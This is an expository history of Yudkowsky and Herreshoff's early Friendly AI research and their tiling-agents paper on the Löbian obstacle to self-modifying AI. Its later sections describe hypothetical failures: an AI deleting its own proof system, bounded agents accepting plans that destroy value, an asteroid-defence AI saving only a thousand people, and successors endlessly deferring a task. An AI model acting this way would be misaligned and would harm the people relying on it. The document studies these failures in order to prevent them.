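# Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's early Friendly AI research at the Singularity Institute

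## Who did the work, and what is known of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made an early attempt at a mathematical theory of safe artificial intelligence. They worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit, in the mid-2000s and again in 2009. They studied how an AI could rewrite its own program and still pursue its original goals. They published almost nothing on this until 2013, when they released a joint paper on one part of the problem. Most of what outsiders know about the earlier years comes from Yudkowsky's essays and interviews, and from people who had talked with the two of them.

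Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979 and had no formal schooling after grade school, was the institute's main theorist from the start.

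"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and remain so as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought such an AI would need. The worry behind the project goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep doing so until it far surpassed human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion".

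In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he at first called "collective volition", as an answer to what the AI's goals should be. Under CEV, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, judged this an improvement on SIAI's earlier guidelines, which had used words like "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He also thought it left some of his older objections unanswered, including that SIAI paid too little attention to politics before the arrival of such a machine. CEV was a prose proposal, still some way from anything a programmer could implement.

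In 2010 a commenter on Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started the year before, divided the Friendly AI problem into two tasks. The first is to define what the AI should want, and CEV is an attempt at this. The second is to prove that the AI's way of deciding will not lead it to change its goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's published work concerns the second task, specifically how an AI can rewrite itself many times and keep its goals.

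An AI that judges each rewrite of itself by its present goals should, unprompted, reject any rewrite that would damage them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people because he doesn't want anyone murdered. But the AI may not be able to foresee what a complicated new program will do, and even small risks add up over many rewrites. In 2009, Yudkowsky spoke of an AI making a billion self-modifications in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that each one had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the goals. The goals would then survive the whole series with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 37 percent. Ordinary testing could not establish an error rate as low as one in a billion, which is the basic case for wanting proofs.

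Forbidding the AI to change its own code does not obviously help. One participant in the same 2010 discussion proposed locking the code and having people check each more powerful successor before turning it on. Others replied that an AI that could not edit itself could still write a better AI from scratch and run it, which raises the same question about goals.

### The Rubik's Cube question

*Say Not “Complexity”* (2007) describes how Yudkowsky came to take Herreshoff on. The essay is part of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series on rationality and AI. Herreshoff competed at the national level in mathematics and computing olympiads, which was enough for Yudkowsky to consider him further. Yudkowsky did not yet know whether Herreshoff could learn to think about AI, so he asked him how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube.

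Yudkowsky wanted to know how a machine might work out the laws of a Rubik's Cube for itself and then reason about how to exploit them. He ruled out writing a program that just solves the cube, which is trivial. The key to the puzzle is what cube-solvers call a macro or operator, a fixed sequence of turns that moves a few pieces where the solver wants them and leaves the rest alone. A person can learn macros from a booklet, but the question was how an AI would come up with the idea of one.

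Herreshoff began by saying that the AI would need complexity to do various things. Yudkowsky told him not to say "complexity". Herreshoff objected that some amount of complexity had to be enough, and Yudkowsky answered that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". He was alluding to his earlier essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which Herreshoff had read. A real explanation makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, but a machine that solves the cube and one that fails can both be arbitrarily complex. Herreshoff understood, compared the word to "emergence", and went back to asking how the thing might actually happen. Yudkowsky remembers thinking that Herreshoff might be teachable. He reconstructed the dialogue to teach readers about empty explanations, so its outline is more reliable than its wording.

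When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met a step they did not understand, which according to Yudkowsky was often, they said "magic", as in "X magically does Y". The word marked a gap they would have to come back to, whereas "complexity" or "emergence" would have felt like an explanation and let them move on. Yudkowsky contrasted this with academia, where he suspected there was heavy pressure to make a model look complete before presenting it. Their notes probably included sketches of how an AI might work, with the unsolved steps labelled as such.

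### Two notebooks and a day off

The *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, filmed on 11 December 2009 to answer readers' questions, gives the fullest description of the collaboration. On a day of Friendly AI work, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff would sit down together, open their notebooks and exchange ideas, with stretches of silence in between. One would propose something and the other would look for the flaw. When a line of thought ran out, they would stop, stare at each other and try to think of another. They worked this way for two to three hours, broke for lunch, and then did another two to three.

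Yudkowsky took off the day after each work session to recover or, if he could manage it, to read mathematics. He said he felt guilty about most of his rest time but not about these days, because he clearly could not work productively on the problem two days in a row. On that schedule, the pair would work roughly 14 to 21 hours a week if they never skipped a session. Herreshoff needed less recovery. Yudkowsky suspected this was partly because Herreshoff was still relatively inexperienced and was not confronting the hardest parts of the problem as directly.

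The two criticised each other's ideas freely, but Yudkowsky did not consider Herreshoff his equal. When a reader asked what would happen to the research if he disappeared, for instance in a freak meteorite accident, Yudkowsky replied that Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Herreshoff's task would be to recognise another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky said that Herreshoff did not yet seem able to replace him, but was young and might develop into the lead, which he would welcome but would not count on. The answer shows that at the end of 2009 Yudkowsky saw no one, Herreshoff included, who could carry on the work in his place. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a Less Wrong critic quoted it as the kind of statement that puts people off thinking about existential risk at all.

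### Precise first, practical later

Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to produce blueprints or something like AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which is mathematically exact but far too demanding for any real computer to run. Yudkowsky said he wanted blueprints, but would probably need to develop theories like AIXI first, because researchers can use them to understand what they are trying to build even though nobody can run them. He would start with a precise but impractical AI and work towards one that was also practical. He did not believe that anyone could start with an imprecise design and make it precise later.

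Yudkowsky's argument was mostly about what experiments can teach. A team that builds something rough will get observations from it, but without a theory it will not know what they mean. The world already had plenty of such data from the narrow AI programs of the day and from human beings, whom he counted as an imprecise general intelligence. It lacked the mathematics, and he wanted a very particular kind, modeled on Judea Pearl's work on probability and causation. He contrasted Pearl's work with the many papers that are full of Greek letters and hard to follow but explain little about intelligence.

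He also specified that "precise" meant that anything a program put forward as a proof had to be a valid one. He could accept not knowing how long the program would take to find it. The billion rewrites would call for this standard, since a wrong step may be catastrophic, while a slow one only causes delay.

Yudkowsky granted that rough-and-ready projects might produce results that a theorist could use, and that people have sometimes invented things by trying them out first. He did not think SIAI should spend its money that way when so many others already were. The least developed part of the plan is the last step, which he described as "translating the math back into reality". He said little in his answer about how anyone would get from an exact theory that no computer can run to an exact design that a computer can run.

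### When, and with whom

In *Say Not "Complexity"* Yudkowsky mentions working with Herreshoff "for a year on AI theory" without saying which year. The essay first appeared on 29 August 2007, according to MinibearRex (2011) in *SEQ RERUN: Say Not “Complexity”*, and it describes the year as past, so the work must have begun by about the summer of 2006. The Rubik's Cube conversation depends on Herreshoff having read *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which Timelines dates to 4 January 2005. If Yudkowsky remembered that detail correctly and Herreshoff had not seen an earlier draft, the two met in 2005 or later, and the year of work fell between January 2005 and August 2007.

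Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also worked together for a second period. In the filmed answers, Yudkowsky mentioned a "decent season of work" with Herreshoff within the past year, after he had stopped posting regularly to Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong and before he started on a book about rationality. Timelines dates his completion of the Sequences to April 2009, so the season probably fell around that summer. He described the routine of notebooks and rest days in the present tense that December, so the evidence for it is strongest for this later period, and it may or may not fit the earlier year.

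Herreshoff's formal position is less clear. Yudkowsky calls him an "apprentice" in the essay, and a Less Wrong commenter in 2010 called him an "apprentice/coworker". Neither term is a job title or establishes whether SIAI was paying him.

The evidence suggests that the group had only two members. Yudkowsky called Herreshoff "the main person" he had worked with, so there may have been others, but he added that if he knew of anyone else who could take over the project, he would already be working with them. Carl Shulman, in the Less Wrong discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, also thought that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work, and Herreshoff a smaller one. Shulman worked with SIAI, so he was in a better position to know than most people who wrote about it.

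Ben Goertzel became SIAI's director of research in 2007, but according to Timelines his work there was limited to OpenCog, a separate open-source AI project. A reader asked Yudkowsky who was the most interesting would-be solver of the Friendly AI problem he had met. He narrowed the question to people who had made interesting progress without his supervision and named Wei Dai, which places Dai outside the project. A commenter on the filmed answers, responding to the question about successors, asked what had become of Michael Wilson. The commenter evidently thought of Wilson as a candidate, but this is weak evidence that Wilson took part in the research. SIAI began hosting visiting fellows in 2009, and a commenter who knew the institute well wrote that their work overlapped with the Friendly AI research only in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. As late as February 2011,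 SIAI still planned to build a Friendly AI team "down the line", according to notes of a conversation with its staff on the website of Open Philanthropy (2011).

### What was in the notebooks

Apart from the 2013 paper, the best evidence of what the research covered comes from descriptions of it in Yudkowsky's biographies. While he was blogging at Overcoming Bias, between late 2006 and early 2009, his entry on the website of the book Global Catastrophic Risks described him as extending decision theory to agents that "think about how to think and change their own source code". A later profile, Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, adds that such agents must keep their preferences stable as they do this. Both descriptions match the Löbian obstacle, the problem that he and Herreshoff eventually published. In this problem, an agent that relies on proofs seems able to trust only successors with weaker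 mathematics than its own.

The work probably extended beyond goals and safety. Yudkowsky calls it "AI theory" in the 2007 essay, and the Rubik's Cube question is about how any mind forms a useful concept. Shulman quotes him as telling an audience that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. If he already thought so in 2005 or 2006, he and Herreshoff may have spent much of the year on how intelligence works in general.

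The research may also have included putting CEV into mathematical form. The commenter who split the Friendly AI problem in two wrote in 2010 that he or she thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's research since 2004 had included this. When another reader asked how anyone could know that if the work was not public, the commenter said it was an impression from conversations during a weekend at SIAI's house, that it might be a false memory, and that he or she had seen none of the research. The claim is plausible, since CEV was recent and clearly needed formalising, but the work on self-modification is better documented, in Yudkowsky's own descriptions and a published paper.

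## The problem they published: can an agent trust a successor like itself?

In June 2013 MIRI released an early draft of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The paper treats self-modification as a special case of building a successor, because an AI that rewrites its program is replacing itself with a new agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a "tiling" agent, one that would approve a successor that decides in nearly the same way, which would approve another, and so on indefinitely. In the post announcing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that he and Herreshoff did the research and then refined it substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a workshop in November 2012. It was refined further at a workshop in April 2013.

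### An agent that acts only on proof

For example, a machine might have two registers, each holding a whole number. The agent's goal is to make the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, so they must be 2 and 6. It earns $20 for achieving this, nothing for leaving the registers alone, and loses $1,000 for any other result. An agent that guessed right 98 percent of the time would still lose an average of 40 cents per guess (0.98 × $20 − 0.02 × $1,000).

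The agent in the paper, A1, acts only after proving that the action will either achieve the goal or do nothing. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, which has axioms, including those of ordinary arithmetic, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A1 could write 2 and 6 itself, but suppose it considers building another agent, A0, that uses the same rule and the same system. Building A0 is also an action, so A1 must first prove that A0 will either achieve the goal or leave the registers alone.

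A1 is not supposed to do this by working out which numbers A0 will write. That would be easy here, but a successor is mainly worth building if it can find answers that its builder cannot. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. A1 therefore has to reason about everything A0 might do at once:

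1. A1 reads A0's program and proves that A0 will write a pair of numbers only after finding a proof in T that they have a sum of 8 and a product of 12.
2. A1 concludes that any numbers A0 writes really do have a sum of 8 and a product of 12.

A1 can read the program routinely, but to draw the conclusion it also needs to know that whatever T proves about the numbers is true. Logicians express this with the soundness schema for T, the set of all statements of the form "if T proves X, then X". Since A1 already relies on T for every decision, one might expect it to have the schema.

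It does not. For example, 3 and 5 have a sum of 8 but a product of 15. To rule out A0 writing them, A1 has to show that T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved that 3 × 5 = 12. A1 would therefore have to prove, using T, that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A0 would write 3 and 5 only if T were inconsistent, in which case A1's own proofs would be worthless too, but A1 still cannot complete the proof it needs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, pointed out that a machine thinking of rewriting itself is in the same position, since it cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

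### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only when T already proves X. This causes no trouble when X is 2 × 6 = 12, because T proves X outright. But it means that A1 can rely on A0's proofs only for statements that A1 could have proved without A0. *Open technical problem*, a post on explaining the theorem, illustrates it with people who will believe a prophecy if they believe that believing it would make it come true.

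The proof uses three rules about provability, which *Kripke Models of Models of Peano Arithmetic* (Henk, 2013) lists for standard arithmetic. Here, □X means "T proves X".

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X, since checking a finished proof is just a calculation.
- If T proves "if A, then B" and also proves A, then it proves B. T can prove this about itself.
- T can prove "if □X, then □□X", which is the checking rule stated inside T.

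Suppose T proves "if □X, then X" for some statement X. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves yields a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then X". The rest of the proof takes five steps.

1. If T proves L, then T proves what L means, namely "if □L, then X".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of X. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if □L, then □X".
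3. By assumption, T proves "if □X, then X". So T proves "if □L, then X".
4. That is exactly what L means, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it proves □L, and by step 3 it proves X.

The argument works for any statement X. If T contained its whole soundness schema, it would prove every statement, including 3 × 5 = 12, and A1 could write 3 and 5 and formally prove that this was correct. Gödel's result about consistency is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

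This is the source of the Löbian obstacle, which is that A1 cannot approve a successor that uses the same axioms. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in a similar way once agents can form self-referential sentences like L. Limited resources don't remove the difficulty either. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing power.

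### Why stronger systems only postpone the problem

A1 could use a stronger system than A0. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the new axioms cover only proofs in T, not proofs in T+1. An agent using T+1 can complete the argument about the registers and build a successor that uses T. Similarly, T+2 is T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and an agent using T+2 can build a successor that uses T+1.

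Each successor has to use a theory one level below its predecessor's. An agent that starts with T+3 can have successors using T+2, T+1 and T, and the one using T cannot approve another of its kind. To make the billion rewrites that Yudkowsky spoke of in 2009, an AI would have to start with T+1,000,000,000, and it could not approve any further rewrites after that.

Starting from an infinite level does not help either. The system T+ω contains the axioms of T+n for every whole number n. An agent using T+ω can trust a successor that uses any of those systems, but not one that uses T+ω itself. It has to choose a particular n, and however large n is, the chain of successors after that is finite. An agent using T+ω+1 can build one that uses T+ω, which then has to make the same choice. These levels are called ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

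Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the agent that built it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any one given height, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove it for all hydras. A system that adds trust in PA's proofs can, so an agent that uses this stronger system but passes on only PA leaves its successor able to prove less than it can.

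### Repairs that do not work

The paper goes through several repairs that look reasonable but fail. One of them counts an action as approved if it achieves the goal or if T proves that it is approved. This is meant to let A1 accept A0's proofs without assuming that they are true. But under this definition, T proves "if T proves that the action is approved, then it is approved" for every action. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is approved, including writing 3 and 5.

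Another repair avoids the obstacle, but only by treating the agent as separate from the world. A1 judges outside actions by whether they achieve the goal, and changes to its own program by whether the new program will follow the same rules. A1 then has to prove only how its new program chooses actions, not that those actions will succeed. But an agent can also build a machine outside itself, and could use that machine to make a change to its own program that the internal rules forbid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that treats itself as part of the world, which they call the naturalistic principle. Weaver's answer also restricts the successor, which may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

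### Herreshoff's waterfall

A more ambitious idea is an endless series of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, each containing the soundness schema for the next. None of them contains its own schema, and the chain of successors never ends. The numbers now go up with each generation without the systems getting weaker.

This version is inconsistent. Every system in the series has the same form, so T0 can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T1 by raising all the numbers by one. T0 already contains the schema for T1, so it can derive the same schema for its own proofs, and Löb's theorem applies. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon 2013) gives another argument, which Will Sawin worked out with some help from Benja Fallenstein at a MIRI workshop that December. They proved that a circular definition of this kind has only one solution. A series in which every system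 is inconsistent satisfies the definition, so it must be the solution. Stiennon shows that Löb's theorem also follows from their result. If T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T with X added satisfies the same definition as T, so they are the same system and T already proves X. However, the proof of uniqueness relies on Löb's theorem, so this is more a restatement than an independent proof.

Logicians can encode any proof as a number. In the paper's working version, each system Tn contains the schema for the next one only on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent can check this for its own n by calculation. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the check always succeeds, and each agent can approve its successor.

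T0 cannot prove that all the checks will succeed, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent, and T (PA, for instance) is too weak for that. So T0 can no longer turn its own proofs into proofs in T1. The paper proves by contradiction that the repaired system is consistent. If T0 proved something false, the fault would have to lie in its trust in T1, so T1 would have proved something false too, and likewise T2, without end. That could happen only if every check succeeded, which would mean that ZF is consistent. If T0 were inconsistent, a fairly weak system could therefore prove ZF consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

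Participants in later discussions call this construction "Marcello's waterfall", which is good, if informal, evidence that it was Herreshoff's idea. It meets the paper's minimum requirement, that an endless chain of agents can each trust the next without any of them falling below T. Its drawback is that an agent using T0 holds the very odd belief that set theory contains a contradiction. T0 can prove that it would be inconsistent if all the conditions held, so the agent concludes that one of them must fail.

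The procrastination paradox also came up in later discussion. Suppose the goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. An agent can prove that its successor will get the button pressed, and so not press it itself. If every successor does the same, nobody ever presses it. One participant thought this a minor problem, because designers could restrict agents to goals whose failure would show up after a finite time. That would exclude "press the button eventually" but still allow "never put wrong numbers in the registers".

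If ZF is consistent, no ordinary number encodes a contradiction in it. T0's belief can then be true only in a nonstandard model of arithmetic, a structure that satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Herreshoff also wrote a note about models of arithmetic, *Provability as a Modal Operator with the models of PA as the Worlds*. Modal logic studies necessity and possibility, and it often treats a statement as necessary if it is true in every possible world. Gödel briefly mentioned treating provability as a modal operator in 1933, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. In Herreshoff's title the worlds are the models of PA, a natural choice because a statement is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA. Henk gave a talk on the same kind of structure in September 2013. In the general theory Henk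 describes, Löb's theorem corresponds to a rule that no path from world to world goes on forever, much as the chains of successors always run out. A Less Wrong commenter who was determined to solve the Löbian obstacle put Herreshoff's note on a reading list but did not expect to find the solution there.

### Fallenstein's unknown number

The paper's other way around the obstacle came from Fallenstein, who published it on Less Wrong as *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). The post started from a talk in which Yudkowsky had asked how an AI could replace itself with a better one that accepts as much mathematics. Fallenstein knew "exactly one trick for that sort of problem" and tried it on a toy game in which an opponent shows the player the source code of a program. The first proof contained a mistake, and Fallenstein posted a new one after a commenter helped. A review of MIRI's work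 on Open Philanthropy's website also credits Fallenstein with the idea and reports that it later passed peer review for a 2014 conference.

The trick, called parametric polymorphism, adds a constant κ (kappa) to the language of T, standing for a whole number that the axioms do not specify. The new system, Tκ, has an extra axiom for each statement X: if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves X, then X is true when κ is replaced by κ − 1.

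These axioms are true whatever whole number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they are true because they impose no condition. Now suppose that they are all true when κ is 5. Everything that Tκ proves is then true when κ is 5, which is what it means for the axioms to be true when κ is 6. The same reasoning goes from 6 to 7, and so on.

To use this system, an agent needs a goal with a time limit of κ steps. Suppose A1's goal is to keep wrong numbers out of the registers for κ steps. A0 will act only after proving that the registers will be safe for κ steps from the moment A0 starts. From this A1 can conclude only that they will be safe for κ − 1 steps after A0 starts. But A0 starts one step later than A1, so those κ − 1 steps end at the same moment as A1's κ steps, and A1 has the proof it needs. A0 can approve its own successor in the same way.

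This system does not imply that set theory is inconsistent, but an agent using it can prove only that things will go well for κ steps, even though people outside the system can see that κ could be as large as they like. It is also unclear what κ would mean to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical demonstrations that an agent can get around the obstacle, not as proposals for how a real AI should think.

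### What the paper leaves unsolved

So far, A1 has known everything relevant about its environment. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then give the agents sensors, so A0 may learn facts that A1 lacked when it built A0. A1 could check that A0 would act well for every combination of readings, but ten on-off sensors have 1,024 combinations, and each further sensor doubles the number. They instead let A1 reason in general about whether A0's beliefs match its surroundings. This takes the full strength of ZF, and A1's own builder would then need a stronger system to trust A1, so the tower of ever-stronger systems returns. They suggest that Fallenstein's trick could probably remove the tower, but give no proof.

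Probability causes a deeper difficulty. Adding an axiom to a logical system never invalidates an earlier proof, so an agent can safely let an unreliable component suggest proofs as long as a reliable one checks them. If the suggester leaves something out, at worst the agent does nothing. But omissions can do harm when the agent acts on expected payoff. For example, the suggester might offer two numbers from a source that is right 99 percent of the time, so that writing them is worth $9.80 on average. If it omits the fact that the source has just malfunctioned, the checker will approve a likely loss of $1,000.

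The paper deals with this by requiring A0 to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. That restores A1's trust, but the agent can then no longer assign probabilities to things it hasn't yet observed, which is much of what probabilities are for. Herreshoff, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Barasz had also worked on systems that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. The tiling paper summarises this work, but no one had yet found a way to build an agent on it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected payoff.

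The final problem concerns agents with limited computing power. Such an agent usually cannot find the best possible action, so it needs some other standard. It might accept any action whose expected score meets a threshold, but the paper shows that this standard can allow very harmful actions. In its example, an agent needs an expected score of 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds a way to get 10¹⁶. It could take that option with probability 30 percent, do nothing with probability 60 percent, and destroy 10¹⁶ units of value with probability 10 percent. The agent would accept this plan because its expected score is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵.

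Alternatively, the agent could start with a default plan and switch whenever it finds something better, as in a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the paper's example, an AI meant to save humanity from an asteroid starts with the plan of doing nothing. The first improvement it finds is to save a thousand people and then shut down, so it does that and everyone else dies. Yudkowsky considered the switching rule underspecified. In the comments on the announcement, he wrote that the paper had not even partially solved the problems of probabilistic and bounded agents.

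## Why so little appeared before 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff probably understood the Löbian obstacle for several years before they published it. In December 2009, Yudkowsky filmed answers to readers' questions, including one about his progress on Friendly AI over the previous five years and the previous year. For the five years, he named timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and a clearer idea of what the problems were. For the previous year, he described his season of work with Herreshoff.

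Yudkowsky had suspected that something would be a problem, and he and Herreshoff tried to solve it or at least pin it down. They did not solve it, but they produced a precise, formal explanation of what they wanted and why they could not get it in the obvious way. They also found one way around the problem, which Yudkowsky called a hack because it lacked some properties that a real solution should have. He divided the work into finding, understanding and solving the problem, and said they were partway through understanding it.

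He did not name the problem, but the Löbian obstacle fits the description well. The obvious way to get an agent to approve a successor like itself is to let it trust its own kind of proof, and Löb's theorem is a formal explanation of why that fails. The hack may have been an early form of Herreshoff's waterfall, which works but leaves its agents believing that set theory is inconsistent. It cannot have been Fallenstein's method, which dates from 2012. There is at least one other candidate for the problem, since Yudkowsky said in a 2011 interview that the usual mathematics of maximising expected payoff goes into infinite loops when an agent modifies the part of itself that does the modifying. The obvious approach fails there too, so 2009 is only the most likely date for the obstacle.

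Other dates are more certain. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Löb's theorem for his blog readers in 2008, so he knew the theorem before that season. In the 2011 interview he described the obstacle, citing Löb's theorem and saying he did not know how to keep a self-modifying AI from examining itself, deciding that it could not trust its own proofs, and deleting the system that produced them. According to the credits in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the main research also came before the first workshop, held in November 2012. If the 2009 report does concern the obstacle, the public draft appeared three and a half years after that report.

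### Two people, part of the time

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that 95 percent of the difficulty of the research would lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, and the rest in proving it. Research of that kind can go on for a long time without producing anything to publish. The proofs were not easy for him either. He had seen Herreshoff prove in 30 seconds a result that he had failed to prove in an hour, and he expected to need at least a year of studying mathematics before he could go much further.

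By then Herreshoff was a Stanford student who worked with Yudkowsky over the summer. If the 2009 season lasted three months and they kept to their usual schedule of every other day, they spent roughly 180 to 270 hours on the problem together, or five to seven working weeks.

Yudkowsky spent much of his remaining time writing. He said in 2011 that he had spent a few years "beating my head against the wall" trying to get other people involved, and had concluded that he needed to start again from the basics. He thought people needed to understand ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for a great many, before they could see why AI research might do more good than a more appealing charity. He wrote the Sequences to teach these ideas, and for a long stretch he published a post every day. He then started on the book about rationality. He had said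 in 2009 that he could not do more than one thing at a time, and at the end of 2011 SIAI still planned for him to return to AI full time once the book was done.

Yudkowsky believed the writing had worked, because SIAI had since grown faster and attracted more interesting people. It was less clear whether the writing had brought in researchers. In late 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director, invited questions from readers in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011). Wei Dai, whose independent progress on Friendly AI Yudkowsky had singled out two years earlier, observed that years of blogging had apparently not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for SIAI, and asked whether this had met the institute's expectations.

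Carl Shulman answered that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing serious interest, and that some had begun doctorates in AI. However, there had not been much of a team or research programme for them to join. SIAI was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of people, because it had little to offer recruits while Yudkowsky was writing to recruit a team.

Money was probably a smaller constraint. According to Open Philanthropy, SIAI's staff said in February 2011 that the full project could cost several million dollars a year once the right groundwork and team were in place. They were not yet in place. Jaan Tallinn, who supported SIAI, said in a conversation that May that it seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). But in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog,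 2011) said that SIAI was short of both researchers and funding for writing up its technical problems. He also said the research team "took a hit" when he moved from researcher to director, which suggests it was small.

### What Yudkowsky held back

Yudkowsky also deliberately withheld some results. In the 2009 answers, he said most of the real progress he and Herreshoff had made consisted of "things I'd rather not talk about". The main exception was timeless decision theory, which he had posted on Less Wrong.

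Yudkowsky said in another answer that if many people understood how intelligence works, one of them would use the knowledge to build a simpler AI to much lower standards, and it would destroy the world. He therefore wanted to confine the understanding to a group small enough to contain no defectors, and he expected that group to build the AI itself. He also worried that if Friendly AI became a fashionable cause with billions of dollars behind it, prestigious people would produce a great deal of noise and drown out the few who could do the work.

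The policy was harder to follow because the safe and dangerous parts of the research overlapped. One reader suggested that a textbook could cover friendliness and leave out how to build powerful systems. Muehlhauser replied that Friendly AI also needs a design capable of using good goals, and that many kinds of progress on such a design would equally help someone build an AI with bad goals. Still, he doubted that most of the research was too dangerous to release. Shulman favoured starting with problems whose solutions would do more for safety than for building AI in general.

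The Löbian obstacle looks like a problem of that sort, but not everyone agreed. When the tiling paper was announced, Wei Dai asked in the comments whether it was wise to publicise the problem. He thought the obstacle might matter as much for making AI capable as for making it safe, because an agent that plans ahead has to predict its own future decisions. Another commenter argued that evolution had produced humans without solving it. Humans predict themselves well enough to plan, but nobody needs them to keep exactly the same goals through a very large number of rewrites. On this view, other AI projects could succeed without a solution, and publishing one would help them little.

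Yudkowsky seems to have become less secretive over time. In 2009 he said there was not much he could say about the season's work, but he discussed Löb's theorem freely in the 2011 interview. If both concerned the same problem, secrecy may explain why he did not describe it in 2009, but it cannot explain why there was still no paper in 2012. Secrecy better explains why the rest of the notebooks went unpublished, since he said directly that he was withholding most of their contents.

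SIAI's secrecy meant that outsiders could not distinguish a withheld result from one that did not exist. In the comments on Muehlhauser's answers, a reader named bryjnar pointed out that SIAI needed people to take it seriously to attract money and researchers, but considered the evidence that might persuade them too dangerous to release. Another reader proposed that SIAI do rigorous work on harmless subjects, so that people would have some reason to trust its work on dangerous ones.

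### The argument over rigour

One of the most popular questions in the 2011 thread came from a user called quartz, who asked how SIAI would address its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Quartz said that essentially no academics believed SIAI was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had said that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of general AI. Quartz argued that, if so, ordinary AI researchers should be able to recognise good work from SIAI, and that they did not. When asked what "rigor" meant, quartz said it meant mathematics precise enough for a leading machine-learning conference or a logic journal, with results that other researchers could use.

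Shulman conceded much of this. SIAI had no PhDs on its staff and published little. He named a handful of academics who valued its work. One was the philosopher David Chalmers, who had called SIAI's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had done so little to tell specialists about it. Shulman thought the main problems were recruiting and secrecy, and said Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he considered relevant to building general AI.

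The economist James Miller wrote that he believed SIAI was doing high-quality research. When another reader asked which research he had observed, he cited Yudkowsky's writings and Shulman's papers, so his endorsement is not evidence about the unpublished mathematics. Quartz's argument has a similar limitation, because AI researchers could not have recognised good work they had never seen.

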